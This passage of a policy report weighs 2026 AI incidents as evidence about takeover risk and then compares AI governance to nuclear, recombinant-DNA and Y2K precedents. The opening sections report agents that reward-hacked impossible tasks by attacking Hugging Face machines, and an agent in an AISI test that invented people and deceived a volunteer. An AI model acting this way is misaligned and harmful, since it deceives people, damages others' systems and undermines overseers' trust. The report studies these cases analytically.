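The review's search for studies ended in August 2025, before the incidents of summer 2026, and the models in those studies were much less capable than the ones that attacked Hugging Face. The review therefore can't refute Christiano's reading, but it does show how little careful testing supported such fears a year earlier.

The incidents fill some of the gaps. The review's main criticism of deception studies was that most told the model to pursue a goal at all costs or strongly steered it in some other way. In AISI's test, the agent invented people and deceived a volunteer without being told to. That makes strategic deception more plausible, although most of the evidence comes from one agent's activity. AISI also doesn't know how far the agent thought the exercise was fictional, and a model that thinks it is playing a part might behave differently if it knew the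 people were real.

The Hugging Face attack gives clearer evidence of reward hacking than of the other properties. The review had questioned whether models would do it without artificial encouragement. OpenAI had not meant to encourage it, but it had given many agents impossible tasks, which strongly encourages cheating.

The attack is mixed evidence of situational awareness. The agents worked out that others like them were running at the same time and learned a good deal about the test, but they were completely wrong about how it was scored. If anything, the attack is evidence against self-preservation, since some agents volunteered to end their own runs.

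### What would change minds

Under both readings, we should expect some incidents like these when capable agents face impossible tasks with their filters off, which limits how much the incidents should change anyone's mind. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that current training methods are leading towards a takeover attempt. If the Hugging Face attack was twice as likely in that case as otherwise, their estimate should rise to about 18%. An incident in which agents fought off an attempt to shut them down might be 20 times as likely, which would raise the estimate from 10% to about 69%.

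A sceptic should therefore look for incidents without the excuses that apply to the present ones, in which the agents are ordinary products with their safeguards on and have tasks they can complete honestly. The most telling sign would be agents noticing that people were trying to stop them and working against those people. If the agents were also running on computers that their developer could not reach or switch off, the incident could meet the full definition of loss of control.

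Someone who agrees with Christiano should be reassured if agents stopped when people stepped in, despite having every chance to continue. It would also be reassuring if developers found the training that produced the July behaviour, changed it, and saw the behaviour disappear in stronger models that could not tell they were being tested.

METR has called for independent investigators to examine AI incidents. The Decoder reports that the questions METR wants them to answer include whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs taught them to misbehave. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

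Laboratory tests may never settle the matter. Uuk and colleagues point out that a fully realistic test of the most dangerous properties may be impossible to run responsibly, since no researcher should release an AI onto the internet to see whether it spreads. Real incidents can supply some of this evidence, but only if investigators can study the models involved. METR could not run new tests on the main model in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had locked it away for safety.

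## How quickly would new capability disrupt work, infrastructure and security?

As a rough rule, a new AI capability will probably change life outside the laboratory quickly when one actor can cause the change alone, and slowly when many organisations have to change first. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July took control of one of its machines within about two days, without needing anyone's agreement. A hospital that wants an AI to read its scans needs a regulator, an insurer, a software supplier and its own doctors to agree, and any of them can delay it for months.

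By this rule, cyberattacks come first and code-breaking second. Damage to physical infrastructure should come a little later, and changes to jobs and firms last.

The slowest organisation can delay new services and also give attackers more time. Suppose 100 firms share a fault in their software, and 99 repair it within a week while the last takes a year. A new service that needs all 100 to cooperate has to wait a year for the last firm, and an attacker who needs only one victim has that year to find it.

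### The attack on Britain's benefits system

On 26 November 2026, the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and benefits in Britain, detected somebody trying to get into its systems and took a range of online services down as a precaution. LBC's *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack* reported that the site for Universal Credit, a benefit that 8.4 million people receive, returned on 2 December. People making new claims still had to prove their identity by telephone or in person, and other services took longer to return.

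The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) makes about 2.5 million regular payments a day, worth some £1.3 billion, and it said these continued as normal. In its notice, *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services*, the department said it had no evidence so far of anyone losing data, and that restoring services too quickly could create a much bigger risk. As far as anyone has disclosed, the disruption came from the department's own precautions. Taking them was probably the right decision, but it means an attacker can close a public service for most of a week without stealing anything.

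Burnham told MPs that the government was "confirming" the use of AI in the DWP cyber attack because of the attack's speed and nature, according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) cautions that the government has not named the tools or methods, and that its assessment is not a completed forensic finding. Speed alone is at most weak evidence of AI use, because attackers have used ordinary automated programs for decades.

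### Cheap attacks on familiar weaknesses

Burnham also said there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. According to ITPro, he meant attacks reported to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency.

The government gave no totals, though, so the comparison could be 7 against 6 or 700 against 600. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks of every kind in the year to August 2026 and classed 80 as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The number of AI-assisted attacks can also rise while the total number of attacks stays the same, if criminals switch from older tools to AI. The NCSC also published guidance on AI-assisted attacks on 24 November, which may have helped victims recognise and report them.

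Other evidence does point the same way. Criminals have started using "autonomous offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model run ordinary hacking tools, read the results and try again. Companies first used these programs to test their own defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that Infrawatch, a security firm, has found them running on 8,105 computers. Some of those computers presumably belong to legitimate testers.

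These frameworks mostly exploit careless mistakes such as leaked passwords, unchanged default passwords and badly configured systems. They make attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC says they don't give attackers any ability that ordinary criminals lacked.

Cheaper attacks can still change who is at risk. Suppose a manual attack costs £1,000 in labour and succeeds once in 100 tries. Each success costs £100,000, so only large victims are worth attacking. If an AI agent cuts the cost of a try to £10 with the same success rate, each success costs £1,000, and a small dental practice becomes a worthwhile target. A practice that changes its factory-set passwords is still protected against attacks that rely on them.

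AI can help defenders too, but they adopt it more slowly than attackers. In ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, says the obstacle is more "organizational politics" than technology. Defenders must answer to their board if an agent crashes the payroll system, while attackers lose nothing by crashing a stranger's computer. The NCSC therefore advises organisations to start with the least risky actions, often those where the AI only advises a person. Chismon calls it an "inconvenient truth" that AI-enabled attacks will grow while automated defence may struggle to keep up.

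The AI Security Institute first found that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February it put the doubling time at under five months, which means more than fivefold growth a year.

### Power, water and refrigerators

Richard Horne, who heads the NCSC, expects AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. His agency's annual report describes one form, the use of AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack (which locks a victim's systems until they pay), as "highly likely". Nobody has reported such an attack in Britain yet.

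One reason to expect a delay before new capability disrupts infrastructure is that power stations and waterworks differ from one another. An attacker who wants to damage a turbine has to know how that plant works, and some of the equipment is decades old. But its age offers little protection, because engineers have since connected many of these systems to the internet, which their designers never intended. Operators also find it hard to fix faults in old equipment.

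An attack on shared software can disrupt businesses without delay. The Korea Times' *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack* (2026) reports that British meat suppliers found their fridges had warmed up overnight after hackers attacked software that supermarkets across Europe use. Nobody seems to have linked AI to that attack.

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and closing doctors' surgeries. The mistake spread within hours because one company controlled the update. Repairs took days because staff had to restart many of the machines by hand. An AI-enabled attack on a widely used supplier could also cause damage quickly and take much longer to repair.

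### What the American agencies said about encryption

Much of the internet's encryption relies on calculations that are easy in one direction and extremely hard in reverse. A computer can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers almost instantly, but nobody has published a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. A large quantum computer could recover them, because it would use quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster. Post-quantum cryptography uses different mathematics that should be hard for both kinds of computer to break.

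AI companies announced two discoveries about encryption within a week. Anthropic announced one on 30 November, a theoretical way for quantum computers to attack the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. Experts say this falls far short of breaking either standard as used today, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*.

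The other discovery concerns encryption in current use. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said that each of them, while testing unreleased models, had discovered weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". These lie in the mathematics itself, so they have been there from the start, but they don't affect the post-quantum standards. The companies told the American government before the public and are keeping their methods secret.

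The government had already responded on 2 December. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, called the AI companies' discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat". But in a joint statement with the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, it said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to the encryption in question (CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes both).

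The two statements are compatible. "Immediate and widespread" rules out a weakness that attackers could use now against nearly everyone, but not one they could use now against a few targets, or later against many. The companies go a little further, saying that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) points out that the agencies did not name the affected systems or give a timetable. Outsiders therefore can't check either claim.

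### Why replacing encryption takes years

Some of the damage may start before anyone can break today's encryption. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Suppose a hospital uses old encryption to send a patient's record in 2028, and the record should stay private for 30 years. The old encryption has to hold until 2058 even if the hospital upgrades in 2031, because the upgrade protects only records sent afterward, not copies that somebody has already taken.

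Governments have brought forward their deadlines for moving to post-quantum algorithms. In 2022 the NSA planned for national security systems to finish the move by 2035, according to Nextgov's *NSA Releases Post-Quantum Algorithms, Aims for Full Implementation by 2035* (2022). A June 2026 executive order called for regulations that would require federal contractors to comply by the end of 2030, according to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026). American and British authorities now aim to upgrade by the start of 2031, the Associated Press reports in WSOC-TV's *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses*. OpenAI and Anthropic intend to finish upgrading their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

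Most organisations first have to find out where they use encryption. The NSA tells operators to make an inventory, require the new standards in everything they buy, and isolate and monitor anything they can't fix immediately. Hardware is the hardest to fix. Many devices check that their built-in software is genuine by using a component that is difficult or impossible to update after purchase, so the owner has to replace the whole machine.

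The switch to post-quantum encryption has been much quicker where a few companies control it. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, says that post-quantum encryption already protects 73% of the human traffic reaching its network (Coin Insider's *NSA Urges Faster Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography*). That figure covers only traffic that passes through Cloudflare. Browser makers and large network companies can switch over millions of connections without users doing anything, but they can't do the same for a bank's old cash machines.

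By keeping their discoveries secret, the companies have given everyone else an unknown amount of time to prepare. That time ends when somebody steals the findings or makes the same discoveries independently, and OpenAI itself notes that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research. Theft is a real possibility. According to Daily Sabah, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below level 3 on a five-level security scale from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Reuters could not verify the report.

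### Half of American firms by 2031?

Ordinary businesses are taking up AI far more slowly. In *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026), the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported that the share of firms using AI in the US Census Bureau's regular survey had risen from about 18% to 22% in eight months, or half a percentage point a month. At that pace, it would take another 56 months, until about 2031, for half of American firms to be using AI.

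A straight line may mislead here because new technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then faster as firms copy one another, then slowly again among the last holdouts. An S-curve that passes through the same two figures and eventually reaches every firm would get to 50% in about 40 months. If half of all firms turned out to have no use for AI, adoption would approach 50% but never reach it.

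The two figures are also rounded and close together, so a small error in either changes the projection a lot. The straight line reaches half in about 75 months if the true rise was 3 points, but in about 45 months if it was 5.

Even if adoption reached 50%, we would know little about how deeply AI had changed those firms. A café whose owner writes menus with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that has rebuilt its lending around AI, so the average can hide rapid change at a few very large companies.

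Individual workers have adopted AI much faster than their employers. In the surveys that Bengio and colleagues cite, use among American workers rose by more than 2.5 percentage points a month. The surveys use different questions and cover different periods, so the comparison is rough. But faster adoption by workers is what the rule would predict, since a worker can open a chatbot without anyone else's approval.

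### Why young workers might feel it first

The clearest sign that AI is affecting jobs is among young workers. In August 2026 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they found no widespread displacement of workers.

The 19% gap compares young people's employment in the exposed jobs with their employment in other jobs, so it isn't the share who lost their jobs. If employment had fallen by 11% in the exposed jobs and grown by 10% in the others, the gap would be about 19%. Slower hiring could produce most of the gap without any dismissals.

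It makes sense that young workers would be affected first. A single manager can decide not to replace a junior programmer who leaves, without changing anything else at the firm. Replacing an experienced programmer is harder because she knows which customers complain and why the old system can't be shut down on Fridays.

Other economists doubt that AI is the main cause. *Looking for the Ladder*, by Google's Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, argues that vacancies in the exposed jobs started to fall as interest rates rose in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. Technology firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic and were cutting back. Google sells AI, so its economists have some interest in the conclusion, but anyone can check the dates.

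The Stanford team had answered part of this objection in 2025 by comparing workers within the same firm. That comparison rules out explanations that affect a whole firm equally, such as more expensive loans, but not those that affect a firm's programmers more than its warehouse staff, such as a slump in software investment.

Studies of unemployment have found less sign of disruption. In October 2025 Yale's Budget Lab found no upward trend in how exposed unemployed people's previous jobs had been to AI. The kinds of jobs held by recent graduates and slightly older ones had not become noticeably more different either. Those results predate the strongest current models, but they cover nearly three years since ChatGPT's release.

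Both findings could be right. A graduate who can't get a programming job and works in a shop counts as employed, and one who stops looking for work and goes back to university doesn't count as unemployed. In each case, the Stanford figures would show one fewer programmer, but the unemployment rate wouldn't change. Neither kind of study can show whether graduates found equally good work elsewhere, which would require following the same people for several years.

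### What delayed the electric motor

The economic historian Paul David gave the classic explanation of such delays in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). He examined the factories of a century earlier to understand why computers had done so little for productivity.

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. Machines had to stand close to the shaft, so owners built cramped factories several storeys high. To run one machine, they had to turn the whole shaft.

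Many of the first factory owners to buy electric motors used them to turn their existing shafts. This saved some fuel but left the factory as it was. The large gains came with "unit drive", in which every machine has its own motor. Owners could then put up cheap single-storey buildings, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one for repair while the rest kept running.

Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They didn't reach half until around 1920. Manufacturing productivity growth sped up sharply in the next decade, and David estimated that the spread of motors could account for about half of the increase.

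Factory owners put off switching to electricity mainly because old factories that still made money were not worth tearing down, and because electricity was expensive at first. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design the new kind of plant. Growing industries such as vehicles and electrical machinery changed sooner because they were putting up new buildings anyway.

### Would software that installs itself escape the delay?

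Unlike a motor, an AI agent might itself do much of the adapting. It could read a company's manuals, write the code that connects it to an old database, and test its own work overnight. This would remove much of the installation cost. It would also shorten the wait for experts considerably, since every copy of the agent would include what the first one had learned.

Most offices also don't need a new building to use software, so existing buildings and equipment are less of an obstacle there. Equipment is still an obstacle in a steelworks or on a farm, where the AI has to work through machinery that the owner bought to last 20 years.

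But someone has to give the agent access to the accounts, accept the blame when it pays the wrong supplier and decide what happens to the staff who did the work before. Cyber-defence is a useful test, because defenders already have tools that could act by themselves and good reason to hurry. According to Chismon, they still hold back because they fear breaking something.

New firms may get around this, as they did with the motor. A company that starts with AI has no old routines to change or staff to retrain, but it still has to win customers. If such firms began with 1% of a market and doubled their share every year, they would take nearly six years to pass half.

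Software that installs itself would therefore probably avoid some of the delay David described, but not all of it. A transition that took 40 years with motors might take 10 with capable agents, and much less in businesses that are easy to enter and lightly regulated. This is a guess, but a 10-year transition would still change the rest of a 50-year-old accountant's career.

### A century of decisions in a decade

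In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought argue that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade or less. They worry that governments would then face a rapid series of major decisions, many of them hard to reverse.

Their argument starts from growth in research effort. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and they estimate that the total thinking AI does is growing more than 500 times as fast. AI's growth is easy to overlook until its share of research becomes large. If AI did 1% as much research as people this year and grew tenfold every year, total research effort would only double over the first two years, then grow more than fivefold in the third.

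As in AI research, more effort doesn't guarantee proportionally more progress. For example, adding researchers won't shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years. Even if MacAskill and Moorhouse are wrong about the full century of progress, they could still be right that the pace would be a serious problem.

If technology advanced at ten times the normal pace, institutions would not speed up to match. A government with a four-year term would face 40 years' worth of new technology before the next election. The NSA's 2022 plan allowed 13 years for replacing encryption, but attackers would make 13 years of ordinary progress in about 16 months.

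Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that inventions have to spread before they matter. For jobs and firms, the evidence so far mostly supports them. But a discovery can force a decision before anyone has adopted it. This autumn two companies found weaknesses in the world's encryption, and the American government had to decide within months what to reveal and whom to warn first. A series of such discoveries could overload a government while the wider economy hardly changed.

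MacAskill and Moorhouse list the kinds of decision they expect. Some of these can be roughly ordered by how few actors could force the decision.

| When | Decision | What would force it |
|---|---|---|
| First | Who may use, copy or inspect the strongest models | One thief or attacker could cause the harm alone |
| First | Whose orders AI obeys in the army, the police and the civil service | A small group could seize power once it no longer needed many people to cooperate |
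| Next | How to stop people making new biological and other weapons | A small team could do it, but would need materials and a workshop |
| Later | Whether some AI systems deserve legal protection | Very many people and firms would have to be using them |
| Later | How to share the income if AI does most of the work | Many employers would have to change first |
| Last | Who may claim resources in space | Somebody would have to build the rockets and mines |

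MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that it makes sense to leave some of the later decisions to people with better AI advisers, but those advisers can't help with any decision that people have to make before the advisers exist. A group that had already seized power could also choose what its advisers recommended.

Some of the later decisions may be easier to make now. No country can mine an asteroid yet, so none would give up much by agreeing to share the proceeds. A country that was about to start mining would have a strong reason to refuse.

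## How governments and scientists responded to the atomic bomb, recombinant DNA and the Y2K fault

MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to settle some questions before anyone has much to lose. The United States tried something similar in 1946, when it alone had atomic bombs and offered to put them under international control. The offer failed, and the nuclear powers didn't accept a binding limit on testing for another 17 years. Biologists warned about recombinant DNA in 1974, and the United States had rules for it within two years. Computer engineers who warned about the Y2K fault persuaded much of the world to repair its software before 1 January 2000, although people still argue about how much of that work was necessary.

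### A forecast of the arms race

On 11 June 1945, five weeks before the first atomic test, seven scientists working on the bomb in Chicago completed a secret report for the American government. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) predicted that without an international agreement, a nuclear arms race would begin "not later than the morning after our first demonstration". It said other countries might then need three or four years to overcome America's head start.

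The Franck Report argued that secrecy wouldn't help for long, because physicists elsewhere already knew the basic science. It also argued that America couldn't corner the supply of uranium, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and very probably had some. The report proposed demonstrating the bomb to other nations in a desert or on a barren island. It argued that a country that had dropped the bomb on a city without warning would struggle to persuade anyone that it wanted to abolish such weapons.

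Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who organised America's wartime research, had also predicted that the country's lead would last three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The forecast was very accurate, though spies at Los Alamos, where the Americans had designed the bomb, helped the Soviets build theirs in that time.

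### Who should disarm first?

In January 1946 the American government asked a small group of advisers for a plan to control atomic energy. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the work at Los Alamos, wrote much of their report. The foreword to the Department of State's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) presents the plan as only "a place to begin". The report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines, run every dangerous plant and license harmless uses.

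The advisers doubted that inspection alone could work, because if every country could run its own uranium plants, inspectors would have to judge what each one was for. If only the Authority could run them, finding any other plant would be enough to prove a violation. The Authority would also do its own research, because inspectors who had fallen behind the science might not recognise a new threat.

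President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old adviser to several presidents, to present the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch added punishments to the plan and wanted no veto "to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The Soviet Union and four other countries could each veto decisions in the UN Security Council. In his speech, which appears in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he warned that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, too little time for a long debate. America would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the control system was working.

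Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban nuclear weapons and then discuss how to enforce the ban, and the veto would stay. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to admit foreign inspectors while America still had the bomb, while Gromyko's required America to give up the bomb with no means of checking that the Soviet Union wasn't building one.

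The Baruch Plan might have failed even with better terms. The Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, indicates that Stalin followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* reports that a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. The Americans did not consider concessions on the main proposal either. Summerscales (2026) recounts in *The Race to Nonproliferation* that Oppenheimer later called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". The Soviet Union abstained in the vote on 31 December 1946, and the plan had failed by early 1947.

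Public alarm had begun to fade even sooner. In the week after Baruch's speech, ten months after Hiroshima, The Spectator (1946) wrote that the first shock of the bombing was already giving way to an "urge to forget the nightmare".

### Eighteen years to a test ban

Congress put atomic energy under a civilian commission in August 1946, a year after Hiroshima. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear materials but doesn't own them, was not founded until 1957. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began an informal pause in nuclear testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed tests in September 1961.

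The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought America and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, and some messages between their leaders took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. This was the first binding international limit on testing, apart from a 1959 treaty that covered only Antarctica.

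The ban left out underground tests, largely because the governments couldn't agree on inspections. Other countries could detect an open-air explosion from its fallout, but a small underground one was hard to tell from an earthquake.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which took effect in 1970, let five countries keep nuclear weapons for the time being, and the other members promised not to acquire any. The test ban came 18 years after the Franck Report, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after it. The arms race continued regardless, and countries built well over 50,000 weapons, according to Summerscales.

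One explanation, from Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), is that the 1968 treaty became possible once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. Hatz (2025) discusses this explanation in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. If it is right, rivals can agree without trusting each other, but perhaps only after the danger has become much greater.

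### Why biologists could stop themselves

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genes from different organisms. In the early 1970s they learned to put it into *E. coli*, a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. Some worried that bacteria carrying a gene from a cancer-causing virus could escape from a laboratory and spread the gene among people.

Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or new toxins, and on those that would insert DNA from viruses that cause cancer or infect animals. The 11 signatories admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". As far as anyone knows, laboratories complied.

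In February 1975, about 150 scientists, along with some lawyers and 16 journalists, met for four days at Asilomar in California. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that they decided, though not unanimously, to let the research resume under strict guidelines. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but now opposed the restrictions.

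The scientists matched precautions to their best guess about the risk. Riskier experiments needed better-sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments had to wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these precautions into formal guidelines in the summer of 1976, two years after the letter.

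The NIH then relaxed the rules as evidence came in. The laboratory strain of *E. coli* turned out to survive poorly in the human gut. NIH researchers also put DNA from a mouse virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The NIH made the first large cuts to the rules at the end of 1978. By the early 1980s, most experiments needed little more than ordinary laboratory precautions.

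Several things made restraint easier than it had been for nuclear powers. Few laboratories had the skills, and many of those in America depended on NIH grants, which they could lose by breaking the rules. Scientists make their careers by publishing, so anyone who did a forbidden experiment would have had to disclose it to get credit. The halt also lasted only seven months and covered only some experiments.

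The field also had little commercial investment at the time, though that was changing. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the halt, and one of the inventors co-founded Genentech in 1976. The NIH guidelines bound only researchers with federal funding, and companies followed them voluntarily. A few years later, a request to stop would have cost shareholders money and would probably have met much more resistance.

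### What Asilomar left out

The organisers kept the discussion to laboratory safety. Leaving out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes made agreement easier. The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* calls the participants "an elite group", and the people who lived near the laboratories were not represented. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard and MIT are, imposed its own pause on the riskier experiments while a panel of residents studied them.

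Leaving out weapons was the more serious gap. Around the time of the meeting, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, a secret organisation that would use genetic engineering to develop biological weapons, although it had signed the 1972 treaty banning them. A promise among scientists who publish their work could not restrain a secret state programme. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that a small, open profession can pause its research, but much weaker evidence that rival governments can.

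According to the magazine Distillations, Berg told an interviewer in March 1977 that calling for the halt had been right at the time, but that he didn't know what he would do if he had to decide again.

### A danger with a date

Programmers in the 1950s and 1960s often stored years as two digits because computer memory was expensive. A computer might therefore read "01" as 1901 and calculate that a loan running from 1999 to 2001 lasted minus 98 years. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem explains in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* that programmers had expected owners to replace the old systems long before the fault mattered, but many owners kept them.

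People who understood the fault, which became known as Y2K, still disagreed about how bad it would be. In June 1998 the committee's chairman, Senator Robert Bennett, said it might be "a bump in the road" or set off a worldwide recession. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* quotes him as saying he didn't know which.

The deadline pushed governments to act. About 120 countries sent delegates to the first United Nations meeting on Y2K, in December 1998. John Koskinen, who led the American government's work on the problem, thought half of them probably weren't sure why they were there. More than 170 countries came to the second meeting, in June 1999, and nearly all had started a serious national effort by then, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000).

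In 1996, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan commissioned a study of the danger from the Y2K fault and urged President Clinton to act. Congress did not pass a general law ordering companies to repair their computers. In October 1998 it limited the liability of companies that shared information about the fault in good faith, and in July 1999 it passed another law that discouraged lawsuits. Companies mostly made the repairs because their own businesses would suffer if they didn't.

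The US Commerce Department estimated that the country spent about $100 billion on the Y2K fault, and a consulting firm put the figure at $150 billion to $225 billion. Worldwide estimates ranged from $320 billion to $500 billion. All are rough, partly because many companies were replacing old equipment that they would have replaced soon anyway.

Little went wrong on the night. In the United States, some Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies charged customers twice, a few places had trouble with emergency calls and a spy satellite worked less well for a time. The committee counted hundreds of problems but no serious disruption. Some faults took longer to notice. In Sheffield, England, staff discovered only in May that a hospital computer had miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and given more than 150 of them wrong results in tests for Down's syndrome.

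### Did the repairs prevent a disaster?

The committee concluded that the Y2K effort had been justified, though it found the lack of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising". Sceptics such as the Australian economist John Quiggin point to countries and small organisations that did much less and also had few problems. Most analysts agreed that Italy, Spain and Russia had spent less per person than the United States, yet they had about as few problems.

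The committee offered four explanations. Outsiders had known little about how far other countries depended on computers or how well they had prepared. Many countries did much of the work in the last two months, using tools and experience from countries that had started earlier, and some set their computers' clocks back. Multinational companies had repaired their foreign offices and pushed their host countries to prepare. Where repairs came too late, staff were on standby or switched to manual operation.

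These explanations are plausible, but the committee thought of them after its forecast had failed. They also weaken the case for spending so much. If a country could manage with a few months of hurried repairs, perhaps others could have too, although someone had to develop the tools first.

A rough calculation shows why the less-prepared countries matter so much. Suppose someone thought there was a 50% chance that Y2K would cause a disaster if nobody fixed it. In a well-prepared country, a quiet New Year was likely either way, say 80% if the danger was real and 95% if it wasn't, so seeing one should have lowered the estimate only to about 46%. In a country that had done little, the chance of a quiet New Year might have been only 20% if the danger was real and still 95% if it wasn't, so seeing one should have lowered the estimate to about 17%. If late repairs and standby staff raised that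 20% to 60%, the estimate should have fallen only to about 39%.

Some Y2K failures went unreported. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents to the official international website, even though news services had reported many in those countries. In Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, Senator Bennett says that many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems. The failures they hid were probably minor, such as faulty invoices, because a national blackout would have been hard to conceal.

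The strongest evidence that the Y2K threat was exaggerated concerns embedded chips, the small computers inside lifts, pumps and power stations. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2% to 3% of them to fail. Tests late in 1999 cut the forecast to 0.001%, or 10 failures per million chips instead of 20,000 to 30,000.

The Y2K fault was real, and banks and billing departments probably had to fix it. The danger to power and water was much smaller than many people feared, so some of the money spent on repairs achieved very little.

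### Why a successful warning can look false

Acting on a warning may prevent the events that would have proved it right. In March 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty may be much of the reason, but some countries might never have wanted such expensive weapons, and there is no way to test what would have happened without the treaty. The Franck Report, by contrast, looks prophetic partly because governments failed to reach the agreement it called for.

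The biologists relaxed their rules after testing how the bacteria behaved, not just because no accident had happened. The lack of accidents could have meant either that the danger was small or that the rules were working. Governments that slow AI down will face the same uncertainty if nothing terrible happens, since supporters will say the slowdown worked and critics will say it was never needed. The argument would be easier to settle if developers recorded what their tests had found and what the safeguards had stopped.

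Comparing those who took precautions with those who didn't would be much riskier for AI than it was for Y2K, because a developer that lost control of a powerful AI might ruin careful developers as well as itself. A country that ignored the date fault mainly endangered itself, and everyone else could watch what happened.

### The cases side by side

| | Atomic bomb | Recombinant DNA | Y2K |
|---|---|---|---|
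| Number of actors | One country with the bomb in 1945, five by 1964 | A small number of laboratories, many with the same public funder | Nearly every organisation that used computers |
| Could outsiders see a violation? | Yes for tests in the open air, often not for underground tests or secret factories | Rarely, until someone published the result | Rarely before the date, but the owner would usually suffer |
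| Known deadline | No, only an estimate of America's lead | No | Yes, 1 January 2000 |
| Commercial stakes | Small, since governments controlled the technology | Small in 1974 but growing by 1976 | Large, and mostly in favour of repair |
| Time from warning to rule | 18 years to the test ban, 23 to the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 2 years to the NIH guidelines | 2 years from Moynihan's study to a law on sharing information, with no general duty to repair |

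### How far AI resembles them

AI today is a little like recombinant DNA in 1974, because only a few companies can build the strongest models. But these companies have no shared funder that could punish them all, and their investors want them to beat one another. They also can't keep the group small for long. With the atomic bomb, Franck and colleagues expected a head start of three or four years, while Narayanan and Kapoor think publicly available AI models are at most a few months behind the best.

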